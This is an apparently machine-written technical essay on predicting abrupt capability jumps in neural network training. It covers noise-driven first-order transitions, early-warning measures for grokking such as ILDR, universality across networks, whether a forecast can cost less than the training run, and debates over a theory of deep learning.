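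Noise can also let a first-order jump happen without the warning of slower recovery. On the surface S(m) = (r/2)m² − m⁴/4 + m⁶/6, a system recovers to m = 0 at the rate r, which is still 3/16 when the preferred state changes. A noisy system can therefore jump while it still recovers quickly from small disturbances. Without noise, the system stays at m = 0 until r reaches zero, so its recovery slows before the jump.

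### Signals that researchers have tried

Hennick and Corlouer say they prove that the spectral heat capacity gives early warning of second-order transitions through critical slowing down. According to the post, it also worked without tuning on deep linear networks, grokking, induction heads and emergent misalignment. But the researchers already knew about the transitions in nearly all of these tests, so the tests do not show how often the signal gives false alarms. Gradual learning could also trigger the signal, a possibility raised by a reader of the post, because losses that fall steadily together also vary together within the window.

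Earlier work had found that grokking occurs almost exclusively at the onset of certain periodic oscillations in the loss. *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens* (2023) attributes these oscillations to the shape of the loss surface, with the network escaping from steep regions around local optima. A theory based on smooth flow would not capture them. But Lyu and colleagues proved that delayed generalisation can occur in a smooth flow, so oscillations cannot be necessary for every kind of grokking.

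Golwala (2026), in *ILDR*, measures whether a network's internal signals form clusters, one for each answer. The measure is

ILDR = average squared distance between cluster centres / average squared distance of examples from their own centre.

The alarm goes off when this ratio, calculated on examples outside the training set, reaches 2.5 times its value at step 3,000. In eight runs on multiplication modulo 97, each with a different seed, the alarm went off an average of 950 steps before accuracy passed 95 per cent (range 500 to 1,300). A rule based on the size of the weights always gave its warning too late.

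The lead overstates how early the warning comes, because it is measured to 95 per cent accuracy instead of to the start of the rise. In five runs of another experiment, accuracy 200 steps after the alarm was 7, 32, 35, 37 and 99 per cent, while guessing would give about 1 per cent. Much of the lead therefore came after a plain accuracy test would have shown the rise. Such a test would always be possible, because calculating the ratio requires the correct answers for the test examples. There was also no lead in single runs trained on 40 or 50 per cent of the table, and Golwala concludes that ILDR doesn't predict how long full generalisation will take.

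Researchers could instead train a second network to recognise approaching transitions. Dylewsky, Kéfi and colleagues (2025), in *Neural models for prediction of spatially patterned phase transitions*, studied such detectors for dryland vegetation. The detectors' performance often changed dramatically when the sources of training and test data were swapped. A detector trained on small networks could have the same difficulty with large ones.

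### Do different networks share universal behaviour near a jump?

Near a continuous transition, some magnets and fluids follow power laws with the same exponents, although their atoms have little in common. Physicists call this universality. If neural networks had it, researchers could measure an exponent in a small network and use it for a large one.

Bifurcation theory provides a limited form of universality. Near a typical meeting of a stable and an unstable resting state, motion along the slow direction reduces to dx/dt = μ − x² after rescaling, so the recovery rate falls as the square root of the distance to the bifurcation. Similarly, in Rawal and DeWeese's theorem on saddle escape, the number of layers with small initial weights determines how the escape time grows, regardless of the network's width or which smooth activation function it uses. The information exponent does the same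 for single-index models, although reusing batches can change the result.

But these results apply close to a known saddle or bifurcation, and nobody knows how to assign such a number to an ability of a language model. Simon and colleagues report growing evidence that networks with different seeds, and sometimes different architectures, learn similar internal representations. They caution that the apparent similarity depends on the measure used. This evidence also concerns what the networks learn, and two networks could reach similar representations through very different jumps.

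A test of universality would compare exponents across tasks and architectures. Bi and colleagues found different critical training fractions for addition and subtraction, but this does not count against universality, because liquids also have different boiling points. They could not rule out that the transition is first-order, in which case the size of the jump would generally depend on the details of the system.

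### Can a forecast cost less than the run?

Evaluating the formula for a linear network takes almost no computing time. But forecasting an abrupt change in a large model might require running so much of the training first that the forecast would save little computing time. Howe's alarm, for example, typically came after most of the wait for the change had passed.

One obstacle is sensitivity to small differences. In *New Evidence of the Two-Phase Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues added imperceptibly small changes to the weights at different stages of training. The networks' response shifted from chaotic to stable as training progressed, which suggests an early period of high sensitivity. If an error doubled every 50 steps during this period, an error of one part in ten million would grow to full size in about 1,160 steps, and making the initial measurement ten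 times as precise would extend the forecast by only 166 steps.

If the later period is stable, a researcher could train through the sensitive part and forecast the jump from there. The amount of training this saved would depend on how long remained before the jump. The timing of a jump may also be less sensitive to the starting point, as in the bifurcation equation, where a rough estimate of the starting point is enough to predict the timing.

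Researchers can already forecast some averages with little compute. They can extrapolate the total loss from smaller models, and with the right scaling they can tune the learning rate on a narrow network and use it on a wide one. They might also be able to forecast another average, the success rate across seeds, without following any particular run.

A forecaster also doesn't have to reproduce the training. Someone who knew that a task was sparse parity, with every label correct, could solve a system of linear equations to find what the network would eventually learn, using a tiny fraction of the computation needed to train it. Nobody has a comparable shortcut for ordinary text, and it is unclear whether one exists.

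### Will there be a theory?

Simon and colleagues argue that there will be a theory of deep learning. They expect a "learning mechanics" that makes precise predictions about averages and other coarse quantities, much as the physics of gases predicts pressure without tracking each molecule. They point out that researchers can measure every weight and gradient in a network, which makes a theory easier to test than in most sciences. They list ten open directions where they expect a solution within the next decade, including solvable models of deep nonlinear learning, a theory of natural data and a formal definition of features.

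Simon and colleagues also answer several objections. One is that decades of work have produced no theory. They reply that the practical success of deep learning is recent and that major sciences have usually taken several decades to develop. They concede that a theory of whole language models will take considerable time, but argue that theories of separate parts are already useful, for example in choosing learning rates. Some critics say that the field needs a theory of data instead, and Simon and colleagues answer that it needs both.

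This programme could succeed without explaining when a particular ability will appear. None of its ten directions addresses when an abrupt change will happen, and single jumps are hardest to see in coarse averages. Progress on solvable models, data and features would still help, because a calculation of the timing still lacks them.

Telgarsky is more sceptical, though mainly about whether theory can keep up with practice. In slides that paraphrase the statistician Sivaraman Balakrishnan, Telgarsky advises theorists who analyse existing algorithms to "Accept being left behind" and those who work on rigour and pretty mathematics to "Enjoy being behind." Telgarsky also writes that, on depth in ordinary networks, "Current theory provides no practical guidance", and describes what theorists know about the path of gradient descent as "scattered results".

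Telgarsky proposes assuming that gradient descent finds a good, simple solution in reasonable time and deriving what follows, much as computer scientists build on unproved assumptions about which problems are hard. Theorists could then describe trained networks without first solving the training dynamics. But an assumption about where training ends does not determine when an abrupt change happens during training, so a theory of such changes would still need to explain the dynamics.
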